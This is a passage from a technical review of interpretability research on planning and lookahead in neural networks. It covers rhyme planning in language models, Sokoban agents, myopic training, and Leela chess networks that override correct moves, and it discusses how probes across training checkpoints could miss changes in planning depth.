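A few attention heads carry most of this information to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top three had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter test, they changed only what these heads had picked up from the last word. Doing this with five heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, or about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at layer 33. Changing random sets of heads or any single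 head had no effect, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and its confidence interval is 48% to 78%. But Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with a different intervention and ten rhyme sounds, and found the same shift around layer 30. The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

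Even in Gemma-3-27B, this experiment shows only forward planning. The model might store the sound of "fright" at the line break and not use it until the end of the next line. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the stored rhyme changes the words in between.

The shift also matters when comparing checkpoints. Suppose that during training a model starts storing information about the rhyme at the line break instead of at the last word. A researcher who patched only the line break would conclude that the model had begun to plan, although it might only have moved the information by a token or two.

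### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, come to a much more generous conclusion, that implicit planning is universal in models from 1B upwards. They tested 23 open models of up to 32B by steering them, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one token. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, they used

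$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}}),$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the model's average activation at that token over 85 first lines with the given rhyme.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

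Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line that ended in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it kept the first two words but finished the line with "bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first lines and the final words from the models' couplets and asked the models to fill in the final words again. For example, if a model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the first line ending in "brick", and still writes "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the words in the line must favour that rhyme. All the models passed this test, and steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as much as normal lines favoured the original one.

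Maar and colleagues also found that, in four couplets, two attention heads in Gemma2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a large difference only at certain words, usually towards the end of the second line. This suggests that much of the preparation for the rhyme happens late in that line.

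They also tested article choice, using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark towards the other noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence of backward planning than it looks, because the steering list contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions. If the model has already begun to favour "an" at the question mark, steering could change the article without going through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen ruled out a similar shortcut by freezing the other features.

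In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) points out a problem with comparing the size of these effects between models. The difference between the average activations had a length of 4 in one small Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model can disturb some far more than others.

### Small models that improvise

Jacopin also tested whether the results on Claude 3.5 Haiku hold for four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a poem whose third line ended in "about" and steered the model towards "around" at the line break. In 703 of 720 attempts, the model began the next line with "around". It then usually completed the line normally, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The steering clearly had an effect, but it changed the next word and not the rhyme at the end of the line.

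Counting only how lines end can mislead a researcher about whether steering worked. With steering, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line that starts with "around" may repeat the word at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines that contained "around" anywhere, the count fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it.

The choice of features may explain this result. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from a word that the model had written. Jacopin searched for features that push the model towards a given word, which may be better at changing the next word than at representing a distant one. Jacopin therefore also ran a patching experiment without features. Two poems differed only in the last word of the third line, and Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from the other poem. The new rhyme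 appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The model normally produced the original rhyme in 357 of those lines, so if it had used the activations there to choose the rhyme, the patch should have switched far more than 11. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, but the model's choice of rhyme didn't depend on that difference.

Jacopin considers three explanations: small models may not plan, they may plan in a way the features don't capture, or they may improvise, choosing the rhyme only when they reach it. The patching result makes a hidden plan at the line break less likely, at least in Gemma 2 2B. Improvisation is the simplest explanation, but Jacopin doesn't claim to have proved it.

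*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also concludes that Gemma-2-2B improvises. Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them earlier didn't change the words leading up to it.

### Planning in code, before and after tuning

The same model does plan in some programming tasks. The researchers call a case planning if it meets two conditions. A feature must favour a later word, and suppressing that feature early must remove the later word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only just before its word appears.

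One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second value. The solution ends with an instruction to sort by `x[1]`, the second value of each pair. When the model was about to write the comma before this instruction, a feature already favoured the "1" that came eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

The researchers examined 60 short Python tasks that the tuned model could solve. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36 as either. In some of the unclear cases, suppressing the feature produced nonsense, which would lack the later word whether or not the model had planned it.

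They then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often still planned, but for the wrong word. In a task requiring a formula for tetrahedral numbers, for example, its features favoured both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from an incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that tuning refined a planning ability the base model already had. Maar and colleagues likewise found that tuned models usually scored higher than base models on their planning measures.

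The comparison is small, and it favours the tuned model because the researchers chose tasks that it could solve. The planning tasks may also have been harder for other reasons. Still, the tetrahedral example shows that a model can still look ahead but fail a task because it looks ahead to the wrong thing. A drop in its score would then give no information about its planning depth.

### Why the studies disagree

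Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Maar and colleagues count a rhyme representation at the last word of the first line as part of a plan, and they find one in every model. Ma and Rui look for a causal role at the line break and find one in a single model. Their measurements largely agree, since both teams could change the rhyme at the last word in most models and at the line break in only a few. But the model has already read the last word, so changing the activations there is a bit like changing the prompt. It would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises, so by itself the effect is weak evidence of planning.

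Models also differ in ways that size doesn't fully explain. Gemma2 9B uses rhyme information at the line break, while Llama-3 70B doesn't. Tokenization doesn't explain the differences either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way as the 27B model and, unlike it, don't use the line break. Nobody knows what sets the few exceptions apart.

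The studies conflict most directly over backward planning in Qwen3 couplets. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it, but Qwen3 models passed the test that Maar and colleagues used. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could look up the rhyme there even if the second line did nothing to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which makes weak preparation easier to detect, but a line could pass their test even if only its last two or three words favoured the rhyme. Both results would make sense if Qwen3 prepares short phrases, as in the "in the night" example, and rarely whole lines.

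A researcher could settle this by deleting the last two words of the line, then three, then four, and checking how far back the remaining words still favour the rhyme. That would give a rough planning depth in words, which none of these studies reports for couplets.

Planning may also be unusually easy to detect in rhyme. In an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin looked for similar groups of features for programming and cooking but found none distinct enough to use. The paper suggests that rhymes have their own features because verse is so common on the web, and that models may plan in other areas in ways that are harder to see.

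Some tests don't depend on rhyme. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) asks a model to write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always hits lengths of up to 10 words. Its errors then grow slowly, and the median error is still under four words at a length of 24. A researcher can set the distance to the final word in advance, which is useful for testing planning at different depths. But the prompt supplies that word, so the model doesn't have to choose a target. The model may also fail by losing count, even if it can look far enough ahead.

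## How represented plans change during training

The chess and rhyme experiments examined fully trained networks, so they don't show whether a represented plan changes before the behaviour that depends on it. The best evidence on timing comes from the two Sokoban teams, who also tested their agents at many points during training. Language model researchers have approached the question differently, by changing which errors the training corrects.

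### When the Sokoban agent's plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million transitions (single steps in the game) for the first 50 million of its 250 million. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes for the agent's movements and box pushes on 1,000 episodes and tested them on another 500. Each checkpoint needed new probes and episodes because the correct answers depend on what the agent does next, which changes as it learns.

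The researchers also measured how much the agent benefited from extra time to think. At each checkpoint, they had the agent attempt 1,000 medium levels with and without five thinking steps at the start, and counted the levels it solved only with the thinking steps.

Across training checkpoints, probe scores rose together with the number of additional levels the agent solved when given thinking steps. This held for all three of the agent's layers. Most of the plan representation appeared early in training, although probe scores after 50 million transitions were still somewhat below those of the fully trained agent.

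It is less clear whether the plan representations or the benefit from thinking steps came first. In the main text, Bush and colleagues write that the agent benefits reliably from thinking steps only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed, which suggests that the plans came first. In the appendix, they write only that the two coincide. That is the safer claim, because the graphs plot extra levels solved against probe scores and have no time axis. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if one lags well behind the other. For example, if both rise linearly over 20 million transitions and then level off, but the second starts 5 million transitions later, their correlation across 50 checkpoints is still 0.97.

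Plotting both against time would reveal a lag of that size, but not one shorter than the million transitions between checkpoints. Noise would make the order even harder to determine. If the agent solves 40 of 1,000 levels only with thinking steps, chance moves that count by about 6 either way, so a small early benefit could go unnoticed for several checkpoints. The probe score is much steadier because it averages over hundreds of thousands of squares, so it could seem to rise first even if both changes began together. Claiming a lead time for a probe therefore requires a behavioural test of similar precision, since the lead may otherwise only reflect the number of test levels.

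An untrained agent moves erratically, so its future steps are hard to predict from anything. Some of the early rise in probe scores may therefore simply reflect more regular behavior.

Another measurement in the same study largely avoids this problem. Bush and colleagues measured how much the probe's score improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of the thinking steps. This compares an agent with itself a moment earlier, so an agent doesn't score higher just because it became more predictable during training. The ability to improve a plan while thinking also appeared early, and checkpoints with more of it gained more levels from thinking. These results also show that the changes happened in the same period, but not which came first.

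### Why the benefit of thinking time shrinks on some levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked their own agent through a longer period of training. They measured the benefit of thinking as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed flat on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

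The decline on medium levels is what one might expect if the agent were losing lookahead. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent may instead have developed better heuristics for when to think, so that it pauses by itself on the levels that require it and gains less from being forced to pause.

The opposite explanation is that the agent came to rely on shallower plans for medium levels. If its plans stop growing after a few ticks, more ticks won't help. The steady benefit of extra ticks on hard levels is evidence against a general loss of lookahead, but the agent's plans could still have become shallower on levels that it can usually solve with familiar patterns.

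A third possibility is that the gain from thinking steps shrinks without any change in planning, because an agent that improves for any reason has fewer failures left to correct. Suppose thinking steps always let the agent solve one in five of the levels it would otherwise fail. If it solves 60% of levels without them, they add 8 percentage points to its success rate. If it later solves 77% without them, they add only 4.6 points. The effect would be weaker on hard levels, where more failures remain, which fits the observed difference. Reporting the share of failures that thinking steps correct, instead of the change in the success rate, would remove this effect.

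To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could take checkpoints from 200 million steps onwards, run them on the same medium levels without forced thinking, and read the plan just before the first push. If the agent has learned when to think, it should pause more often on the levels that need thinking, and its plan should be at least as long and accurate as before. If it has lost lookahead, the plan should be shorter, and extra ticks should lengthen it less than they used to. The researcher could also test whether distant parts of the plan still affect the next move.

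The existing probe results can't settle this. Bush and colleagues studied a different agent from the one in which the decline occurred, and they stopped taking checkpoints at 50 million transitions, long before the decline began. Their finished agent had better plan representations than the 50-million checkpoint, but its training ended at 250 million transitions, near the start of the period in question.

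### Making it cheaper to wait

The ordinary Sokoban agent can only move, so it has to walk in circles when it needs more time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the agent for 800 million steps with an added action that does nothing. The penalty for each move was still 0.1. They set the penalty for waiting at 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, and trained three agents with each.

The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. The total number of steps spent waiting or circling fell only slightly, so waiting mostly replaced circling. This count excludes circles after the last box is placed, because an agent that has ruined a level circles until time runs out. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, which the researchers describe as similar performance, although a ten-point difference is not trivial.

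This experiment shows that the penalty for taking time affects what the agent does while it plans, which matters when comparing checkpoints. Circling drops sharply in the versions with a small penalty for waiting. A researcher who counted only circles might conclude that those agents planned less, when they had only switched to a less penalized way of getting the same time. The experiment doesn't show whether planning depth changed, because it compares waiting, circling and success, but not the length of the plans.

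Besides incurring the penalty, six steps of waiting delay every later reward by six steps, which multiplies its value by 0.83 at a discount factor of 0.97 and by 0.53 at 0.9. An agent that trains with a shorter horizon therefore has less incentive to pause for extra computation. A drop in waiting and circling combined might be an early behavioural sign of a shorter horizon, detectable without a probe, but no one seems to have tested this.

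### Training a language model for myopia

Wu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on training for myopia. Ordinary training adjusts a language model's computation at each word partly to reduce errors on later words, which encourages a kind of preparation that Wu and colleagues call pre-caching.

Myopic training prevents errors in predicting later words from changing the computation at earlier words. The architecture stays the same, and the model can still use information from earlier words. But training improves the computation at each word only for predicting the next one, so any help it gives later predictions is a side effect.

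More formally, let $\ell_i$ be the average error at position $i$. It depends on the weights that the model uses at position $i$ and on those it used at earlier positions. Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

The last argument is the set of weights at the present position, and the others are the weights at earlier positions. So with the past held fixed, no other weights would do better at the immediate predictions. The myopia gap compares the best total error that myopic weights can reach with the best that any weights can reach:

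$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the sum of the errors when the model uses the same weights everywhere. The gap can't be negative. If it is near zero, the model loses almost nothing by never preparing. In practice, researchers estimate it by training one model each way and subtracting the losses.

To check that the method can detect preparation, Wu and colleagues built a task where preparation is useful. At each position, the model receives a random number $x$ and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output $x$. If the switch is on, it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. A small model can't compute ten sines at once, so it should compute the sine for each number as it arrives and store the result. The stored sine doesn't help with the current output, and it may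 never be used if the switch is rarely on.

The table gives the loss for different probabilities that the switch is on, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero would get 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
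| 1 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned to store sines for later use even when nine out of ten were never used. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the models' activations after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation. The myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero.

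### How much myopia costs on real text

Myopic training hurt performance much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch in both ways. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the ordinary model gave the correct token a probability about 13% higher on average. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from reading earlier text. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse later.

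In a second comparison, the researchers measured how much the ordinary GPT-2's prediction of the next word suffers from helping with later words. They trained a model that received its information about earlier words from the finished ordinary model, so it could devote all its own computation to the next word. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, at 3.26, so helping with later words worsens the ordinary model's next-word prediction very little.

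Wu and colleagues studied Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one further on 10 million short sequences, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two versions grew with model size. This suggests that myopic training would harm today's large models more than it harms GPT-2, although none of the models tested was close to that size.

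The Pythia runs are especially relevant because the models had already finished their normal training. Myopic training then removed the incentive to prepare for later words, much as a developer might do by accident when shortening a training horizon. But Wu and colleagues compared only losses and benchmark scores, and didn't probe for information about later words during training. The gap they found may also understate the effect of longer myopic training, because the features used to prepare for later words don't disappear as soon as the incentive does. Some may persist for a long time because they do no harm.

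The myopia gap also measures something other than planning depth. The gap is enormous in the sine task, where the model stores a fact about the current number for later use. This isn't lookahead as defined here, because no information about the future affects the model's current output. Conversely, a model whose computation at each position was optimized only for predicting the next word could still look ahead by a few words if that helped it choose the right article. Myopic training should most affect plans like the rhyme that Gemma-3-27B stores at the line break, which is of little use for predicting the first word of the next line.

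### Later work on the same training signal

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, although the models were smaller. As Wu's team had stressed, the gap depends on both the model and the text, so a value from one dataset is a poor guide to the value on another.

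Rofin and colleagues also looked for what the myopic models were missing. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require preparation. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token comes. In the ordinary models, corrections from later words contributed to this feature, starting at a recognisable point during training. The researchers take this as a hint that the model was forming a new mechanism then, but they don't link it to a change in the model's output.

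Some tasks become impossible to learn under myopic training. In one such task, the model reads random tokens and then has to write whichever token most often followed "A". It needs to mark each token that comes after an "A" while it is still reading, even though the mark doesn't help it predict the next token. A two-layer model couldn't learn this under either version of myopic training that was tested.

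One method traces a feature to its sources by training a model twice with the same starting weights and data order. The finished first model defines the feature, and the second run shows which corrections built it. The method can help explain a training run after it ends, but it can't be used to detect problems during the run.

Other researchers have strengthened the signal from later words instead of removing it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on star graphs with two arms. Ordinary next-token models chose the right arm 50% of the time, no better than chance, however much data they got. Models that also predicted the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples. On a logic puzzle that requires values for many variables at once, accuracy was 10% for next-token models and 87% for models that predicted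 seven tokens.

Huang and colleagues explain the star-graph result with a simplified two-layer model. Predicting the second node after the centre, which is the goal itself in their smallest graph, requires the first layer to find the goal. This part of the loss trains the first layer independently of the second. Once the first layer attends to the goal, the second can learn to look up the node that leads to it. With next-token training, the loss falls only when both layers improve together, and the model never learns the solution. Like the earlier comparisons of training objectives, this one doesn't show whether the lookahead would remain after a switch back to next-token training.

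Represented plans depend on the training data as well as the loss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models trained to find long paths hold a lot of information about several later steps before they write the first one, while in models trained on text from a formal grammar, such information declines steadily with distance. Both results hold for next-token and multi-token training. A developer might therefore reduce how far ahead a model plans without changing the objective, by replacing tasks that require distant planning with tasks that don't.

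### Other features across reinforcement-learning checkpoints

Several studies from 2026 track a language model's internals during reinforcement learning. None measures plans, but they show how internal and behavioural changes can diverge.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model over 13 checkpoints while it trained on rewards for correct answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They then planted errors in the model's own worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from its activations. The main probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These differences were within the margin of error, so the model's accuracy improved without a detectable change in how it represented mistakes.

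A flat result like this could mean the probe is too crude to detect change. Bangera and Gupta tested this by training the same kind of probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer and close to chance during the reasoning. So the method could detect change, and most of the change was in how the model produced its answer. Researchers studying planning depth would need a similar check before they could treat a flat probe score as reassuring.

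They also found that a modest increase in the number of examples raised the probe scores by about 0.10, more than twice the spread across checkpoints. A comparison between checkpoints should therefore give every probe the same amount of data. Bush and colleagues used the same number of episodes for each checkpoint, but episode length changes as an agent learns, so their datasets differed in size. Their probes are tiny and had many examples, so serious distortion is unlikely.

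Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that internal change came early. They decomposed a model's activations into features shared across 13 checkpoints, and around 86% of the total increase in feature activity happened in the first 50 training steps. Most of the features that grew were for formatting, such as line breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Adding them to the original model raised its score under strict formatting rules from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as reinforcement learning achieved. Its ability to reach the correct answer changed much less, and improved later and more slowly, from 30.0% to 40.8% over a further 2,000 steps.

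Nearly all of the internal change happened at the start, so someone tracking only its size could have mistaken it for the beginning of better reasoning. An early internal change is a useful warning only if the later behaviour depends on the feature that changes.

With a fixed set of features, such as the labelled channels in the DRC agent, researchers don't need a new probe at every checkpoint. But Du and colleagues built their feature set from activations pooled over all the checkpoints, so it was available only after training ended. A developer who wanted early warning would have to build the set from the checkpoints available so far, and it might miss features that appear later.

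*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) comes closer to planning because its tasks include Sokoban. It probes a vision-language model at 11 training checkpoints. The image-processing part of the model barely changed, but probe accuracy in the deeper layers of the language part rose, mostly within the first three checkpoints. This resembles the early rise in the DRC agent, but the probes measured how well the model encoded the state of the game, so they don't show whether it represented its later moves.

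### Gaining lookahead and losing it

In one well-known case, an internal measure changed long before test scores did. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113. The network soon memorised all its training examples but failed on new sums for thousands of passes through the data. Then its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

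Researchers worked out the algorithm the finished network used, which is built on sines and cosines, and then measured how much each earlier checkpoint relied on it. This reliance had grown steadily while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped when the network discarded the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

A chess or Sokoban network that knows many patterns might keep its usual scores while its lookahead weakens, just as memorised answers kept the new algorithm from showing in test scores during grokking. But the grokking measures worked because the researchers already knew the algorithm, which they had learned from a network that had finished changing. To detect weakening lookahead in the same way, researchers would need to understand the mechanism before it starts to weaken. That is realistic for the DRC agent, where researchers have already identified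 the channels that store distant moves, but much harder for a language model.

Representation and behaviour may also change in a different order when a network loses lookahead than when it gains it. A network can't use a plan before it represents one, so when lookahead emerges, the representation has to come first, if only briefly. When lookahead disappears, the network might stop using distant plans while still representing them. Behaviour would then change first, and probing would not reveal the change in advance.

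No published study seems to have tracked represented plans while someone deliberately shortened a network's lookahead. Bush and colleagues probed for plans at many checkpoints, but only while planning was improving. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the benefit of thinking decline on medium levels, but they have no matching curve for the plans themselves. Wu and colleagues gave trained models a myopic objective and measured only the result. Their Pythia experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with saved checkpoints and probes for later words, and the smaller Pythia models need little computing power.

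## When represented lookahead and behaviour come apart

A network can represent a winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela does this, and the usual tests for lookahead gave much the same results on them as on puzzles that Leela solves. A probe would not reveal a similar mismatch between what a network represents and what it plays if one developed during training.

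### Reading Leela's preferred move at every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total of activations. The policy head, the last part of Leela's network, turns the final total into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues also applied the policy head to the totals after earlier layers, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero but keeping the rescaling steps that Leela performs after each addition. This readout, called a logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped computing at that layer.

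Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer, but those decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide the cases that matter here, in which a middle layer ranks a different move highest.

Sandmann and colleagues checked that the readouts made sense by having the readouts play each other in a tournament. Ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

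In one puzzle, Black wins material by sacrificing a rook on g4. The table shows the probability of that move and of the two rook moves that overtake it.

| Move | After layer 10 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice on g4 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

Neither of the other moves gives up any material, but both throw away the win.

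### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is Leela's top choice after some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required that Leela give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. Leela could therefore finish the combination if the first move was made for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

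The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

With so many layers to read, the correct move could come out on top somewhere by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures, for example, and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated all three of the earlier lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

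- **Patching.** The third move's target square again mattered most in the middle layers, before the first move's square took over. In 85.9% of the puzzles they tested, patching it did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares.
- **Ablation.** Cutting the link in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as it had in solved ones.
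- **Probing.** Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller on unsolved puzzles than on solved ones. Probe accuracy was also lower on the unsolved puzzles. This may partly be because they were harder, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

These tests show that lookahead is present, but not that it produced the solution in the middle layers. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated lookahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the L12H12 link, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. When they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%. The true share of puzzles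 solved by lookahead may be higher, because the information can take other routes, but the network may have solved some of the remaining puzzles with simpler rules.

Leela also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. For each forgotten puzzle, the researchers ran the network again after the correct move and after the move Leela chose. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move. This doesn't show that the network detects its mistake when choosing a move, because the estimates come from the positions after the moves. On the original position, the average win probability was only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles, it rose to 75.6% after the correct move. So neither of Leela's outputs reflects the win until the winning move is on the board.

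### A learned preference for safe play

Leela's top choice usually changes from the correct move to another very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the last attention step, when only one feed-forward step remains.

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. These terms score properties such as king safety and threats. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a term $c$ on average:

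$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the term. If a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that lowers it by 40, the result is 5. In ordinary games, the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

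The researchers then steered the network against this preference at every square. The most effective version, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped much less.

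The network did not necessarily have a finished solution in all of those 71.7% of puzzles, because with the same steering it also solved about a third of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Perhaps steering makes it favour sacrifices in general, which helps because so many puzzle solutions are sacrifices. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. But when the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the gain for the correct move still arose in the final layer, which supports the idea that steering mainly weakens a late override. They don't know how the network implements the preference.

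Leela's training objective doesn't explain the errors either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates its training data on the forgotten puzzles, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. Training would therefore have rewarded the correct move if such positions had come up, but they probably never did. A preference for safe moves works well in most games and carries over to the few positions where it is wrong.

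The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the lookahead and steering experiments on only one.

### How a check can miss a loss of foresight

A probe-based check can miss a drop in planning depth, or raise an alarm when the network still plans as well as before.

The forgotten puzzles show how a late override could cause a miss. Suppose a network chooses between a sacrifice and a safe move. The safe move scores 1. Lookahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score, but a late layer subtracts a penalty because the sacrifice looks risky. The log odds of the sacrifice are its score minus the safe move's score.

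| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of lookahead | 3 | 3 |
| Late penalty | 1 | 3 |
| Log odds of the sacrifice | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of the sacrifice | 73% | 27% |
| Log odds after a patch removes 2 points of lookahead | −1 | −3 |

A probe on the middle layers would find the same continuation at both checkpoints, but the network would play the sacrifice only at the earlier one. Patching would also miss the change if the researcher reported only the drop in log odds, which is 2 at both checkpoints. Similarly, in a real forgotten puzzle, cutting the L12H12 link lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. This is a large effect in log odds, but Leela gets the puzzle wrong with or without the link.

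The example shows that effective foresight could shrink during training while the probe reading, and even the causal effect in log odds, stay the same. Nobody has shown that training produces this change. Sandmann and colleagues compared different puzzles in one finished network rather than the same puzzles at different checkpoints.

One remedy is to count how often an intervention changes the chosen move. Another is to apply the logit lens at each checkpoint and compare the share of puzzles that any layer solves with the share that the output solves. A growing gap would suggest that the network increasingly overrides its own solutions. Some gap is normal, though, and late changes are often improvements. On the puzzles that Leela solves, the readout after layer 13 ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time. The readout also skips whole layers, which puts the network in an artificial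 state, so the gap could change because the policy head gets better or worse at interpreting unfinished activations.

A network can also keep representing a plan that no longer influences its output. Taufeeque and colleagues could read their Sokoban agent's future steps fairly well, but editing them changed its action as intended only 7.1% of the time. Rhyme information is likewise readable in Qwen3 32B at the line break, but the model doesn't use it there. If training removed the influence of distant moves, the representation might remain because nothing in training would remove it.

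Editing only the distant part of a plan at each checkpoint would test whether the network acts on that part, but an edit that fails to change behaviour doesn't prove the network ignores the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak edits may do nothing, while strong ones can make the agent act randomly. They also suspect that some of their edits failed because each changed only one square and left contradictory information at the others. The right strength may differ between checkpoints, so a researcher who tuned it only on the first could mistake a badly calibrated edit for a loss of planning depth.

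### False alarms from old probes and new formats

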